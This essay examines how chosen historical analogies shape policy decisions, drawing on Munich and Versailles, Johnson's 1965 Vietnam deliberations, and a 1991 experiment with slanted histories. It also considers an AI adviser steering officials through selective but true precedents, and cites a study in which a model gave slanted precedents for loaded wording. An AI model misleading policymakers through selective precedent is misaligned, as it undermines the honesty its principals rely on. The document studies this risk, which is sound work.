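# Historical analogy as a means for AI advisers to persuade policymakers

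## What a historical analogy is and why the choice of precedent matters

A historical analogy is an inference that two events from different times, which are alike in one respect, are also alike in another. Policymakers (elected leaders, senior officials, legislators, military officers and their close advisers) rely heavily on such inferences. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, calling historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". Past events can inform a decision well, but whoever chooses the event can influence the decision without saying anything false. An AI adviser, meaning a language model that officials or their staff use for briefings, options or recommendations, may now make that choice.

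Suppose a government's larger neighbour demands a border province that it lost in an earlier war and where most people speak its language. The neighbour is already moving troops. The minister asks for one page by the evening on whether to resist or negotiate.

One adviser cites Munich to argue that the minister should resist. At the conference there in 1938, as Gural recounts in *Is This Another Munich?*, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain granted Hitler the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, hoping that this would satisfy him. German troops entered Prague the following March, and Europe was at war within a year of the conference.

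Another adviser cites Versailles. In 1919 the victors of the First World War settled the peace terms among themselves and handed them to Germany to sign. Germany lost territory and owed reparations. Resentment of the treaty persisted in German politics for the next two decades, and Hitler campaigned on overturning it. The adviser concludes that the minister should negotiate while the neighbour still has a government worth negotiating with.

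Neither page contains a false sentence. Both advisers draw on the same stretch of German history, but the second starts nineteen years earlier.

Munich and Versailles are the source cases, the past events the advisers reason from. The border dispute is the target case, the present situation they reason about. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) also call the source the "base" and note that it is typically more familiar than the target. A mapping is the set of matches an adviser draws between the people, countries and causes of the two cases. A lesson is a causal claim about the past event, that a certain policy led to a certain outcome, which the adviser applies to the present.

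| The border dispute | Mapping from Munich, 1938 | Mapping from Versailles, 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | Hitler's Germany, bent on expansion | Defeated Germany, with a grievance |
| The government that must decide | Britain and France, who conceded | The Allies, who dictated terms |
| The province | The Sudetenland | The territory that Germany lost |
| The lesson | Concession invited the next demand | Dictated terms bred a later war |
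| The advice | Resist | Negotiate |

The Munich column fits awkwardly in a way that a hurried reader is unlikely to notice. The government in the dispute would be giving up its own land, as Czechoslovakia did, but it is also making the choice itself, whereas Britain and France made that choice at Munich.

### Four steps, and the one where people are weakest

Psychologists divide analogical reasoning into stages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists retrieval, mapping and evaluation, and counts the drawing of inferences as part of mapping. With inference on its own line there are four steps:

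1. Retrieve. A past case comes to mind, or somebody supplies one.
2. Map. The reasoner matches the parts of the two cases by the role each part plays, so that Hitler corresponds to the neighbour's president because both are making the demand, whatever else separates them.
3. Infer. Some part of the source case is tied to the matched structure but has no counterpart yet in the target. The reasoner projects it across. Hitler came back for more, so the president will come back for more.
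4. Evaluate. Nothing guarantees the inference, so the reasoner checks that the matches are consistent, that the conclusion does not contradict known facts about the target, and that it bears on the goal. Here that means looking for evidence that the neighbour wants anything beyond the one province.

The first two steps depend on different kinds of similarity. In early experiments, researchers gave people cases to remember, then showed them new cases to see which of the old ones they recalled. People mostly recalled cases that were similar on the surface and missed those that worked in the same way. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, say that similar characters and settings typically trigger recall.

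Critics objected that memorising a researcher's stories is an artificial task, and some evidence supported them, since people produce many more analogies when trying to persuade someone. Others replied that those people might be inventing analogies rather than remembering them. A 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, addressed both objections by using popular films that the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant received a situation that paralleled a scene from one of the films and had to come up with a persuasive analogy for it. The share of participants who used the film was 70% when the situation also resembled it on the surface and 30% when only the underlying structure matched.

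When people map one case onto another, they prefer to match whole systems of causally connected relations, and they can do so even when the objects involved look nothing alike. People are better at judging a precedent than at finding one because, as the psychologist Dedre Gentner wrote in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning* (1987), surface similarity has more influence on which cases they remember than on the inferences they draw once they have an analogy.

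An adviser who supplies a precedent saves the official from having to find one. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, describe being given a relevant example as the ideal situation for a reasoner, because it removes the retrieval step. It is ideal if the adviser is honest and has looked widely. If not, the official's better judgement at the later steps gives less protection than one might expect. Inspection may well catch a precedent with a bad mapping, but one with a good mapping will pass, and inspecting it can't reveal whether the adviser left out three equally good precedents that point the other way.

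It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ministers. The experiments used films and short stories, and no one's career or country depended on the answers. Experts retrieve structural matches better than novices do, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and in ordinary life, cases that are similar on the surface often have a useful structural similarity too. But experts in government are seldom also experts in history. The Strategist treats President Kennedy, who drew on Barbara Tuchman's account of the outbreak of the First World War during the Cuban Missile Crisis, as an exception, since most officials have no time to learn more history than they absorb from their culture and institutions. Similarly, War on the Rocks reports that the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May found in 1986 that history tended to enter policy debates as simple analogies from the past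 that proponents themselves remembered.

### When a language model supplies the case

Governments have obvious reasons to delegate the search for precedents to language models. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policymaking work into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting, and describes uses for language models in each, from searching more text than a team could read to writing fluent first drafts. A request for precedents involves all four kinds of work.

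Models are also good at completing analogies, at least short ones. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), raters scored answers from people and six models to word problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". The models' answers scored higher on average. Of 1,869 rated answers that only the models had produced, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. These four-word problems are much simpler than analogies between wars.

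*Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether models can find historical analogies. Given the name and description of an event, a model had to propose a past event with a similar background, process and result. The test set had 20 well-known analogies with accepted answers and 160 events without accepted answers. In the method that worked best, the model proposed five candidates, a second module either picked one or sent the batch back, and a Wikipedia lookup confirmed that the events had happened. The models, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3.1, are much weaker than today's best models, so the scores matter less than the kinds of error. Without the added steps, the models tended to propose events that shared countries or people with the original rather than its central idea. The psychologists found much the same tendency towards surface likeness in people. The second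 module accepted the first batch about nine times in ten.

In the study's most relevant test, which was small, Li and colleagues gave the model two descriptions of the same controversial event. They described the crowd at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 once as protesters who believed that nobody respected their voices, and once as rioters trying to overturn a legitimate election. The model compared the first to the storming of the Bastille and the second to the Reichstag fire. The wording did not always change the precedent. For example, two opposed accounts of Edward Snowden's leaks both produced the Pentagon Papers. These few hand-picked cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show that the wording of a question can introduce a slant before the model has chosen a precedent. A staff member who types a loaded description may therefore get back a loaded precedent, even if nobody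 intended to persuade anyone.

### Argument by example

Aristotle called this form of argument *paradeigma*, usually translated as "example". In *Prior Analytics* he works through a case close to the minister's, in which a speaker argues about whether Athens should fight its neighbour Thebes. Thebes had fought its own neighbours, the Phocians, and the war had turned out badly for Thebes. From that one war the speaker takes a general rule, that fighting neighbours is an evil, and applies it to Athens and Thebes. Aristotle describes this as reasoning "from part to part", from one particular case to another by way of a rule that covers both. Its weak point is that, unlike induction proper, it "does not draw its proof from all the particular cases", and it goes on to apply the result to a new one.

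That gap is enough for a dishonest adviser to mislead policymakers, because the rule about neighbours seems to come from many wars but rests only on the one the speaker mentioned.

Citing more precedents strengthens an analogy only if the speaker has not left out the ones that point the other way. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle imagines someone arguing that Dionysius wants a bodyguard so that he can become a despot, because Peisistratus and Theagenes of Megara each asked for one and then became despots. The speaker adds every other such case he knows, but mentions no one who asked for a bodyguard and did not become a despot.

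Greek rhetoric sorted speeches by what the audience had to judge. A deliberative speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), advises an assembly to do something or warns against it, so its listeners must judge future events. Aristotle thought examples were best suited to this kind of speech because people have little besides the past to help them judge the future. His own examples support different policies. He uses the Phocian war to argue against fighting a neighbour, and elsewhere he has a speaker urge preparation for war with the Persian king because Darius and Xerxes had each seized Egypt before crossing the Aegean.

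### Which event, which facts, which lesson

An adviser makes at least three choices on the way to a one-page precedent, and each can tilt the decision.

The most visible choice is which event to cite. World Politics Review's *The Past's First Lesson* complains that hawks tend to see another Munich in any diplomacy with an unpleasant regime, and doves another Iraq in any intervention. Either event belongs to a reference class, the full set of past cases comparable to the present one, and most of those cases are obscure. In 1921 the League of Nations settled a dispute between Sweden and Finland over the Åland Islands, whose people spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden. Finland kept the islands, the islanders got guarantees of autonomy, and Sweden accepted the result. The case is a decent match for the border province, but few ministers would recognise it. According to *Precedent*, an entry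 by the French research laboratory ICAR, a past event can serve as a precedent only if the audience already shares it as a reference. This requirement keeps the number of usable precedents small, and many of them are disasters.

An adviser also chooses which facts about the precedent to include. Munich gave Britain almost a year to add modern fighters and radar stations, but it also gave Germany the Czech border fortifications and, soon afterwards, the Czech arms industry. The adviser also chooses which differences from the present to mention. The Strategist points out that critics who likened concessions over Ukraine to Munich were treating it as unimportant that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. That view may be defensible, but it is harder to defend openly than the bare claim that this is another Munich.

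The same event and facts can support different lessons. Gural draws the usual one from the Munich conference, that nobody should give an inch to a murderous dictator. The conference also supports a narrower lesson, that a concession is dangerous when the other side's aims are unlimited, which would lead the minister to study the neighbour's aims before answering. It supports a lesson about process too, since Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks that gave away part of its territory.

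An adviser can mislead through any of these choices without making a claim that a fact-checker could show to be false. The choice of event can mislead because of the cases left out, even if everything said about the chosen event is true. Similarly, each fact the adviser includes may be true, but the omitted facts would change how much weight it deserves. The lesson can be false, but it is a claim about cause, so checking it would require knowing what would have happened if Britain had refused, which no archive can show.

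Selective precedent means citing a true past case, or true facts about it, because they favour a conclusion, while leaving out comparable cases or facts that do not. Aristotle illustrates the general fault with a play by Theodectes, in which someone defends Orestes for killing his mother after she had killed his father. The speaker argues that a woman who kills her husband should die, that a son should avenge his father, and that Orestes did just these things. Both premises may be true, but the speaker does not say who should kill the woman, and Aristotle suggests that the fallacy is one of omission.

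Whether an adviser was wrong to omit a historical case depends on why the adviser left it out and whether the reader could have found it. Omission alone is not wrong, because a one-page briefing leaves out nearly everything. Judging the adviser's reasons and the reader's access to the case requires something like the critical questions that argumentation theorists ask about each type of reasoning.

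### The links between a chosen precedent and a changed decision

An AI adviser can steer a government by its choice of precedents only if several separate conditions hold, and doing something about it requires two more. No known study tests all of these conditions together with an AI system, chosen precedents and real policymakers, so the evidence for each comes separately.

- Precedents affect decisions. The rival view is that officials decide first and look for a precedent afterwards; The Strategist holds that the people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. The American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam are a good place to test this.
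- Selecting true material is enough. If readers changed their minds only when someone lied to them, ordinary fact-checking would deal with the problem.
- AI systems can persuade in this way. Finding a plausible precedent, as the models of *Past Meets Present* could, is not yet persuading anybody with it.
- People in office yield to it. They may know more than the volunteers in experiments, or have firmer views, or simply have less time.
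- An observer can tell it from honest argument, which also selects, and also hopes to convince.
- An observer can detect it in practice, in a briefing where every sentence is true and the evidence of slant is whatever the adviser did not write.

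## The 1965 decision to fight in Vietnam

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson committed American ground troops to a war that South Vietnam's army was losing. The Geneva Conference of 1954 had left Vietnam divided between a communist North and a non-communist South. In the South, insurgents called the Viet Cong were fighting the government with men and supplies from the North. On 7 June General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked Washington to more than double his troops. *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015) follows the next seven weeks through recordings of Johnson's telephone calls.

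Johnson's advisers kept comparing Vietnam to earlier wars and crises. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to test whether such comparisons shape decisions or only justify them. He argued that three analogies (Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu) can account for the choices the United States made. This is the fullest test of whether precedents affect decisions. Every adviser in it was human, so it provides no evidence on whether an AI system could influence decisions with analogies.

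Korea was the most recent major American war. In June 1950 the communist North invaded the South, and a mainly American force drove it back. General Douglas MacArthur then advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and China entered the war. The fighting ended in 1953 close to where it had begun, with South Korea intact. In Vietnam, France had been fighting for seven years to restore its colonial rule when the communist-led Viet Minh captured its garrison at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954. Within months France had negotiated its exit.

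### Six uses of an analogy

Khong's theory, the Analogical Explanation framework, holds that officials use an analogy to do six things. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, quotes the list. Here is how each one works for an official in 1965 who has Korea in mind:

1. Define the situation. Vietnam is an invasion of one state by another, and not a civil war.
2. Judge the stakes. If the invasion succeeds, communist governments will try the same elsewhere.
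3. Find a remedy. Send American troops.
4. Estimate the chance of success. Troops saved South Korea, so they can probably save South Vietnam.
5. Judge whether the remedy is right. It is right to defend the victim of an attack.
6. Look for dangers. China may come in, as it did in 1950.

The longer list makes the theory easier to test. A president who has already chosen war and wants to justify it to the public needs an aggressor and a just cause, but has less use for a private warning about China. Almost any form of intervention could also be justified as stopping aggression. If the analogy explains why officials preferred one form to another, it probably did more than justify the decision.

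### Five options and three precedents

On 20 July, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave Johnson the options of withdrawing, holding on with about 75,000 troops, or expanding substantially (McNamara 1965, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*). He wanted to expand, which meant about 175,000 troops in 1965 and perhaps 100,000 more in 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*.

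In his memoirs, Johnson divided the choice more finely, into five options, three of which would escalate the war (*Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*). The United States could bomb the North into submission with the Strategic Air Command, its heavy bomber force. It could go on a war footing, call up reserves and declare a state of emergency. Or it could give the commanders the troops they asked for with as little publicity as possible, which is the option Johnson chose.

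The ratings below apply Khong's framework to the arguments of that summer. They are a reconstruction, not Khong's own scores.

| Option | Judged by Munich | Judged by Korea | Judged by Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the North into submission | Stops the aggressor | Risks war with China | Little guidance, since France had no such force |
| Withdraw | Invites the next aggression | Gives up a country that troops could save | The least bad course |
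| Hold at about 75,000 troops | Too weak | Too weak | Defeat, slowly |
| Send more troops on a war footing | Stops the aggressor | Could work, but may alarm China | Defeat, at a higher price |
| Send more troops quietly | Stops the aggressor | Could work, with less risk from China | Defeat, at a higher price |

An official who reasoned only from Munich would reject withdrawal but would have no reason to choose the quiet build-up over the bombers. An official who also reasoned from Korea, where intervention had worked until MacArthur went too far north, would choose the build-up because it would send enough troops to hold South Vietnam without giving China cause to join the war.

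There is good evidence that Johnson thought along these lines. Herring reports that Johnson told Westmoreland, "I hope you don't pull a MacArthur on me!" In his memoirs, Johnson objects to a war footing because North Vietnam would turn to China and Russia, which would then have to increase their aid. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) likewise holds that the Korean example helps explain the military options officials chose as well as the decision to intervene. It adds that by 1968, when those options had failed, officials seemed to have forgotten why they had chosen them. The incoming secretary of defense, Clark Clifford, could find no one to explain the strategy.

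But officials disagreed about the lessons of Korea. Johnson and his civilian advisers remembered the Chinese intervention and the political damage it did to President Truman. Senior officers remembered a stalemate, and this time they wanted to use the weapons they had and win quickly. Herring quotes one of them, Creighton Abrams, calling a war like Korea "a compromise with principle". At a White House meeting on 21 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, George Ball, the under secretary of state and the main opponent of escalation, showed Johnson a chart that plotted Korean War casualties against public support for that war. Ball predicted that as casualties rose in Vietnam, the pressure to strike at the North would become very great.

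So officials who had Korea in mind could still want to do different things, depending on which part of the war they took the lesson from.

### Why the French defeat did not persuade Johnson

Ball's main precedent was the French war. He had worked with the French during Dien Bien Phu, as he recalled in an interview that Columbia University published. In a memo of 1 July, which Teaching American History publishes as *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, he argued that nobody had shown that white troops, in any number, could win a guerrilla war in the jungle among people who refused to help them. Without a compromise, he expected a long war with no fixed limit on the number of American troops.

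McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had already sent Johnson a rebuttal. Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) reproduces the memo, dated 30 June, which does not name Ball and refers only to a suggestion made "in some quarter". Bundy compared the politics, military position and domestic opinion of the French and American wars, and concluded that they were alike only on the surface. He argued that France had been a colonial power fighting an independence movement and was divided and unstable at home, while the United States was politically strong and was helping a people who had asked for help. In the latest Harris poll, 62% of the public approved of how Johnson was handling Vietnam.

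The point about colonialism was fair, and Ball never really answered it. On 21 July he said his doubts did not come from thinking the United States was in a bad moral position. He used the French war to predict failure but left aside the most obvious reason the French had been so unwelcome.

Bundy's other comparisons are weaker than they look. He set France at the end of its war beside the United States near the beginning of its own. Ball's warning was about what a long war would do to American opinion, and no poll from June 1965 could settle that. (Even then, 32% of the public thought the country might be in a land war it could not win.)

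The troop numbers have a similar problem. Bundy counted 470,000 troops on the French side in 1953 against 350,000 Viet Minh, or about 1.3 to one. For 1965 he counted 320,000 American and South Vietnamese troops against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, or about 1.6 to one. In a separate paragraph, he disclosed that North Vietnam had a regular army of over 300,000, which he described as "remaining in the background". If that army joined the war in full, it and the Viet Cong would outnumber the American side by about three to two. Putting it in a separate paragraph made the comparison look better for the Americans.

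Still, Johnson took one of Ball's points seriously. On 21 July, Ball said he doubted that a Western army could win in an Asian jungle. Johnson told McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to think hard about that doubt, and later named it as one of his two basic worries. He needed little convincing, as Herring finds no optimism in his telephone calls that summer.

The French precedent probably failed mainly because it was evidence that the war would go badly, which Johnson already feared, while he and most of his advisers cared more about the cost of leaving. Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger if it broke the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to lose to guerrillas. But the French case was a poor guide to how leaving would affect American alliances, so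 Ball had to argue that point without it.

Ball also had little to offer in place of the war. "You haven't proposed an alternative course," Johnson told him in the morning session. That afternoon Ball proposed making demands that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that the North would then control the country. Bundy agreed with much of Ball's argument, but objected that acting on it would go against everything the administration had said and done.

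### The case that the decision came first

The dates in July 1965 support the rival view. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, summarises a cable that the deputy secretary of defense, Cyrus Vance, sent to McNamara in Saigon on 17 July. According to that summary, Vance reported that the president had approved a plan to send 34 battalions. Ball made his case at the White House four days later.

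Herring's account also roughly fits the view that Johnson invoked Munich to persuade the public. Johnson seems never to have seriously considered withdrawing. He waited almost six weeks to answer Westmoreland, partly to allow time for deliberation "or at least the appearance of deliberation", and partly so that Congress could pass Medicare and the voting rights bill. He liked Ball to argue "the devil's side", but did not take Ball's proposal seriously. On the telephone, Johnson mostly explained his refusal to leave by saying that allies would stop trusting America, and he described withdrawal as cowardice. In the televised announcement on 28 July, he brought up the lessons of appeasement.

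Other officials had reasons for fighting that did not depend on winning. In a memo of 7 February, which the historian KC Johnson excerpts in *Vietnam & Cold War*, Bundy recommended sustained bombing of the North and thought it worthwhile even if it failed. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, assigned 70% of the weight among American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. A precedent about the chance of victory has little relevance to officials who think like this. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5* describes the troop decision as "more basically, a debate over objectives" than one over strategy.

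*Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) found the same thing when it examined how the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected congressional members' decisions on Iraq during the Gulf crisis of 1991. It concluded that ideology and party determined the members' choices, and that the analogies were mostly "post-hoc justifications".

Congress is a good place to test whether analogies shape decisions, because hundreds of members face the same choice and a researcher can check whether party predicts it better than historical analogies do. But members of Congress are also the people one would most expect to use analogies to justify positions they already hold, since they argue in public, answer to voters, and belong to parties that have usually taken a side. A president choosing in private among five ways to conduct a war has more left to decide.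 Taylor and Rourke's result is therefore strong evidence against taking speeches at face value, but weaker evidence about what happened in the Cabinet Room in 1965.

Mumford argues that since the start of the "War on Terror" in 2001, policymakers have increasingly used analogies to justify positions they already held for ideological reasons. He proposes adding a seventh item to Khong's list, the supply of ideological rationales. Khong had distinguished analogies, which are specific and concrete, from schemas, which are general views of the world. Mumford says that officials in the Bush administration chose analogies to fit their worldview. Those who saw world politics as a struggle between freedom and tyranny compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and the comparison then seemed to confirm that view. Officials who choose analogies this way will rarely come across a precedent that counts against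 the policy they prefer.

Mumford acknowledges that the practice predates 2001. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower and compared the Egyptian leader Nasser's seizure of the canal to Hitler's early moves. Eden hoped to win American support for military action.

Most of Mumford's evidence comes from speeches, articles and memoirs, where analogies used as justification are easiest to find. At least one of his examples suggests that an analogy was used to make a decision instead of justifying one. On 12 September 2001, President Bush complained at a National Security Council meeting that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. He had Vietnam in mind, and wanted to prepare the public for a long war instead of a quick and spectacular strike. Those at the meeting already accepted that the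 United States should respond and were working out what kind of war to fight, much as Johnson's advisers had been.

### What the private record can settle

Khong's best evidence against the view that analogies were only for the public is that officials also used them among themselves in secret. At the meeting of 21 July, Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Johnson was about to send back to Saigon as ambassador, said that staying out carried a greater risk of world war and compared it to "our indolence at Munich". Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid battle, as they had against the French. When Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving South Korea, Bundy answered, "It is not analogous." Bundy's memo on the French war runs to nine pages in the archived copy, *Memorandum for the President* (1965), so he very likely thought the comparison could influence someone.

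Officials also seem to have taken their precedents from their own lives. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Mumford cites, found that politicians tend to draw on events they experienced at first hand, events that marked their generation and the last war. Ball had worked with the French. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. Officials looking only for a useful justification would have had no need to favor events from their own careers.

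Jervis and Ernest May are best known for showing how badly leaders use history. May complained in 1973 that policymakers looking for an analogy "seize upon the first that comes to mind" without asking how it might mislead them. Jervis wrote that people "pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened". Khong uses findings from psychology to explain the same failings, which are consistent with the memory experiments, where people tended to recall cases that were similar on the surface. This criticism assumes that analogies influence decisions, because a bad analogy would do no more harm than a good one if leaders had always decided beforehand.

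The private record still leaves a lot open. Lodge was speaking to the president in that closed meeting, so he may have mentioned Munich because he believed the comparison or because he thought Johnson would. The officials Khong interviewed already knew that the war had been a disaster, and it is easier to admit to having learned the wrong lesson from Korea than to having sent men to fight for the sake of appearances. Historians also can't test whether Johnson would have made the same decision if the Korean War had never happened.

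Even the quiet build-up, which the Korean analogy explains, has another explanation. Vance also reported in his cable of 17 July that Johnson would try to push through a call-up of the reserves. By 28 July Johnson had dropped it. He had settled on sending troops before the meetings of late July, but the form of the escalation changed during them, as one would expect if he feared China. He told Senator Richard Russell that calling up the reserves would be "too dramatic" and would alarm the Soviet Union and China. But a call-up would also have meant a debate in Congress while his domestic programme was still going through, and Herring thinks that domestic politics was the main motive. Both explanations predict the same choice, so we cannot tell from the choice which is right.

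The explanations from analogy and from domestic politics may not be fully separate. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that losing Vietnam would have started a debate at home even more destructive than the one that followed the communist victory in China in 1949. This is also a historical analogy, although it draws on a quarrel in Washington rather than a war in Asia. A historian who attributes the decision to domestic politics still has to explain why Johnson expected such a debate, and part of the reason is that he remembered 1949.

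Johnson would probably have sent troops whatever precedents his advisers had cited at the July meetings. His beliefs about credibility and about what Americans would forgive were too firm by then to change, though history had helped form them. He was less settled on how to escalate. The Korean War probably influenced that choice, but the record does not show how much.

### What this means for an adviser

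If precedents can change decisions, an adviser who wants to influence one should look for a question the policymaker hasn't settled. Ball used the French war to argue against the commitment itself, and failed. A precedent had a better chance of influencing whether to call up the reserves, because Johnson was still undecided. Russell, who doubted the whole enterprise, reminded him that calling them up during the Berlin crisis of 1961 had got the Kremlin's attention. Johnson remembered the political trouble it had caused. The same precedent could support either answer. If a staff member asked a language model for "lessons from past reserve call-ups", the model would be addressing this kind of open question, though few people would think of its answer as advice on whether to go to war.

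An adviser would also be more persuasive with a precedent that officials already like. Bundy gave a point-by-point rebuttal of the French analogy, which went against the policy, but the notes of the meeting record no reply to Lodge's Munich analogy, which supported it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* advises officials to compare two, three or four past episodes instead of relying on one. Johnson's advisers had at least three, but this did not help much because they examined only the unwelcome one carefully.

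If leaders instead decide first, the adviser has less influence over the decision and more over how others receive it. Johnson had effectively made his choice before he spoke about appeasement on television, but Congress and the public had not made theirs. A precedent can also make a policy harder to abandon, because a president who has publicly said that leaving would be another Munich cannot leave without admitting to appeasement. Here the official is in control, and the AI adviser would not need any aim of its own. It would only need to quickly supply a good precedent for whatever the official had already decided, as often as the official asked.

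To tell which of these happened, one needs to know whether the precedent came up before or after the decision. For 1965, historians had to wait for secret cables and telephone recordings to become public. A government that keeps its staff's exchanges with an AI adviser would know from the start when requests were made, though not when the minister privately made up their mind.

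## Four accurate histories of one war that led readers to different analogies

Historians can't rerun July 1965 with different facts about Korea, but psychologists can run a similar test on volunteers. During the 1991 Gulf War, Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, gave each student one of four short histories of the Second World War and asked them to match the people and countries of the new war to those of the old one. Only the choice of facts about the precedent varied, so the experiment tests whether selecting true facts can change an analogy. The students did not have to make a decision, and two psychologists wrote the histories, not an AI system.

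Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked Iraq the following January. Supporters of the war compared Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, to Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. Spellman and Holyoak thought it barely an exaggeration to say that the United States had gone to war over an analogy. That claim probably goes too far, given Taylor and Rourke's results for Congress, but the experiments don't depend on it.

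If Saddam is Hitler, President George Bush could be either Franklin Roosevelt or Winston Churchill. Roosevelt led the same country as Bush, and it supplied most of the Allies' arms, but it entered the war only after Japan attacked it, more than two years after Germany invaded Poland. Churchill led the early resistance to Hitler, as Bush led the resistance to Saddam, and on that view the United States of 1991 corresponds to Britain.

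On 17 and 18 January, just after the coalition attacked, Spellman and Holyoak surveyed students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Of the 122 who tried the matching task, 42 gave answers complete enough to analyse. Twenty-one of these matched Bush to Roosevelt and the United States to itself, 13 matched Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain, and the other eight matched Bush and the United States to counterparts from different countries. Many students knew very little about the Second World War, and 41 of the 122 gave no match for Bush, the United States or both. Spellman and Holyoak saw an opportunity in this, because reading a short history might determine which matches such students made.

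### What each history included and left out

For the second experiment, between 13 February and 15 March, the researchers recruited 76 students and wrote four three-paragraph histories, drawing on two history books. All four open with the same paragraph on Hitler's seizure of Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, then diverge.

The Churchill–Britain history describes how Churchill had long opposed giving in to Germany, how he inspired the British, and how his general Montgomery fought the Germans in North Africa. It mentions that Roosevelt won re-election in 1940 after promising to stay out of foreign wars. It says that Churchill pleaded for American supplies but not that any arrived, and it leaves out the D-Day landings.

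The Roosevelt–US history leaves out the election promise and Montgomery. In this version, Roosevelt wants to enter the war from the start and arms the Allies, American planes bomb Germany, and the American general Eisenhower commands the landings in France. It ends with the United States winning the war with British help, which swaps the two countries' roles in the ending of the first history.

The other two histories are meant to separate praise for a leader from praise for his country. The Churchill–US history praises Churchill as a leader but gives the United States the larger national role. The Roosevelt–Britain history praises Roosevelt and Eisenhower but covers less of what the United States did and credits Britain with the victory.

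Spellman and Holyoak call all four histories historically correct, and nearly every sentence in them is. But the Churchill–Britain history places Montgomery's desert campaign in a period when the United States "was not involved in the war", and mentions Pearl Harbor only afterwards. Montgomery took command in the desert in August 1942, eight months after Pearl Harbor. Which country won the war is also more a judgement than a fact, especially as none of the four histories mentions the Soviet Union, whose armies did most of the fighting against Germany on land. So the histories did slightly more than select accurate facts.

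### What the readers concluded

The researchers told students to suppose that Saddam was analogous to Hitler, whether or not they found the comparison appropriate. The students then wrote down the most natural match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush. Fifty of the 76 gave one clear match for Bush (Roosevelt or Churchill) and one for the United States (itself or Britain). Of the other 26, half left out at least one of these matches and half gave several answers where the researchers needed one.

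| History the students read | Answered Roosevelt and the US | Answered Churchill and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt–US | 11 | 1 |
| Churchill–Britain | 2 | 11 |
| Roosevelt–Britain | 6 | 1 |
| Churchill–US | 1 | 11 |

The table covers the 44 of 50 students (88%) who kept the leader and his country together. The first two histories clearly led readers to the matches that Spellman and Holyoak intended, but the two crossed histories did not. Of the 22 students who read a crossed history and answered clearly, at most three gave the intended answer.

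The crossed histories still influenced their readers. Most matched Bush to whichever leader the history praised, and then matched the United States to that leader's country, even when the history played down that country's part.

The experiment had no group that read a neutral history. The January survey gives a rough idea of how students would have answered without reading a history, and there Roosevelt led Churchill 21 to 13 among the coherent answers. The Churchill histories reversed that majority, and the Roosevelt histories enlarged it. The 88% figure excludes students who gave no clear answer. When they are included, the share giving the intended answer falls to 58%, or 11 of 19 readers, for each of the first two histories.

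The histories also influenced which country students matched to Saudi Arabia, although none of them discussed that match. Saudi Arabia resembled wartime Britain in some ways, since it had asked for American help, housed the coalition's troops and come under Iraqi missile attack. Among students who matched the United States to itself, six of the 11 who gave a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Among those who had matched the United States to Britain, none of 15 chose Britain again, and most chose France or Poland. An adviser who praises Churchill may therefore change how a reader sees Saudi Arabia, even without mentioning it.

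### Why the coherent matches won

Spellman and Holyoak had predicted this pattern from ACME (the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine), a computer model that Holyoak had built with the philosopher Paul Thagard. In the model, three pressures shape a mapping. Holyoak and Thagard (1997), in *The Analogical Mind*, illustrate them with Aaron, a two-year-old whose mother always kissed his bumps better. When she said that her own hand hurt, Aaron offered to kiss it.

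Similarity of meaning favours matching things that are alike. It helped Aaron connect one injury with another, but on its own it would also have matched his mother to herself, and he would have told her to kiss her own hand. Structural consistency favours matching things that play the same role. Aaron was injured in the old case and his mother in the new one, so each took the other's role. Importance to purpose favours matches that bear on what the reasoner wants. Aaron wanted to stop the pain, so he thought of earlier injuries rather than mornings when she had dressed him.

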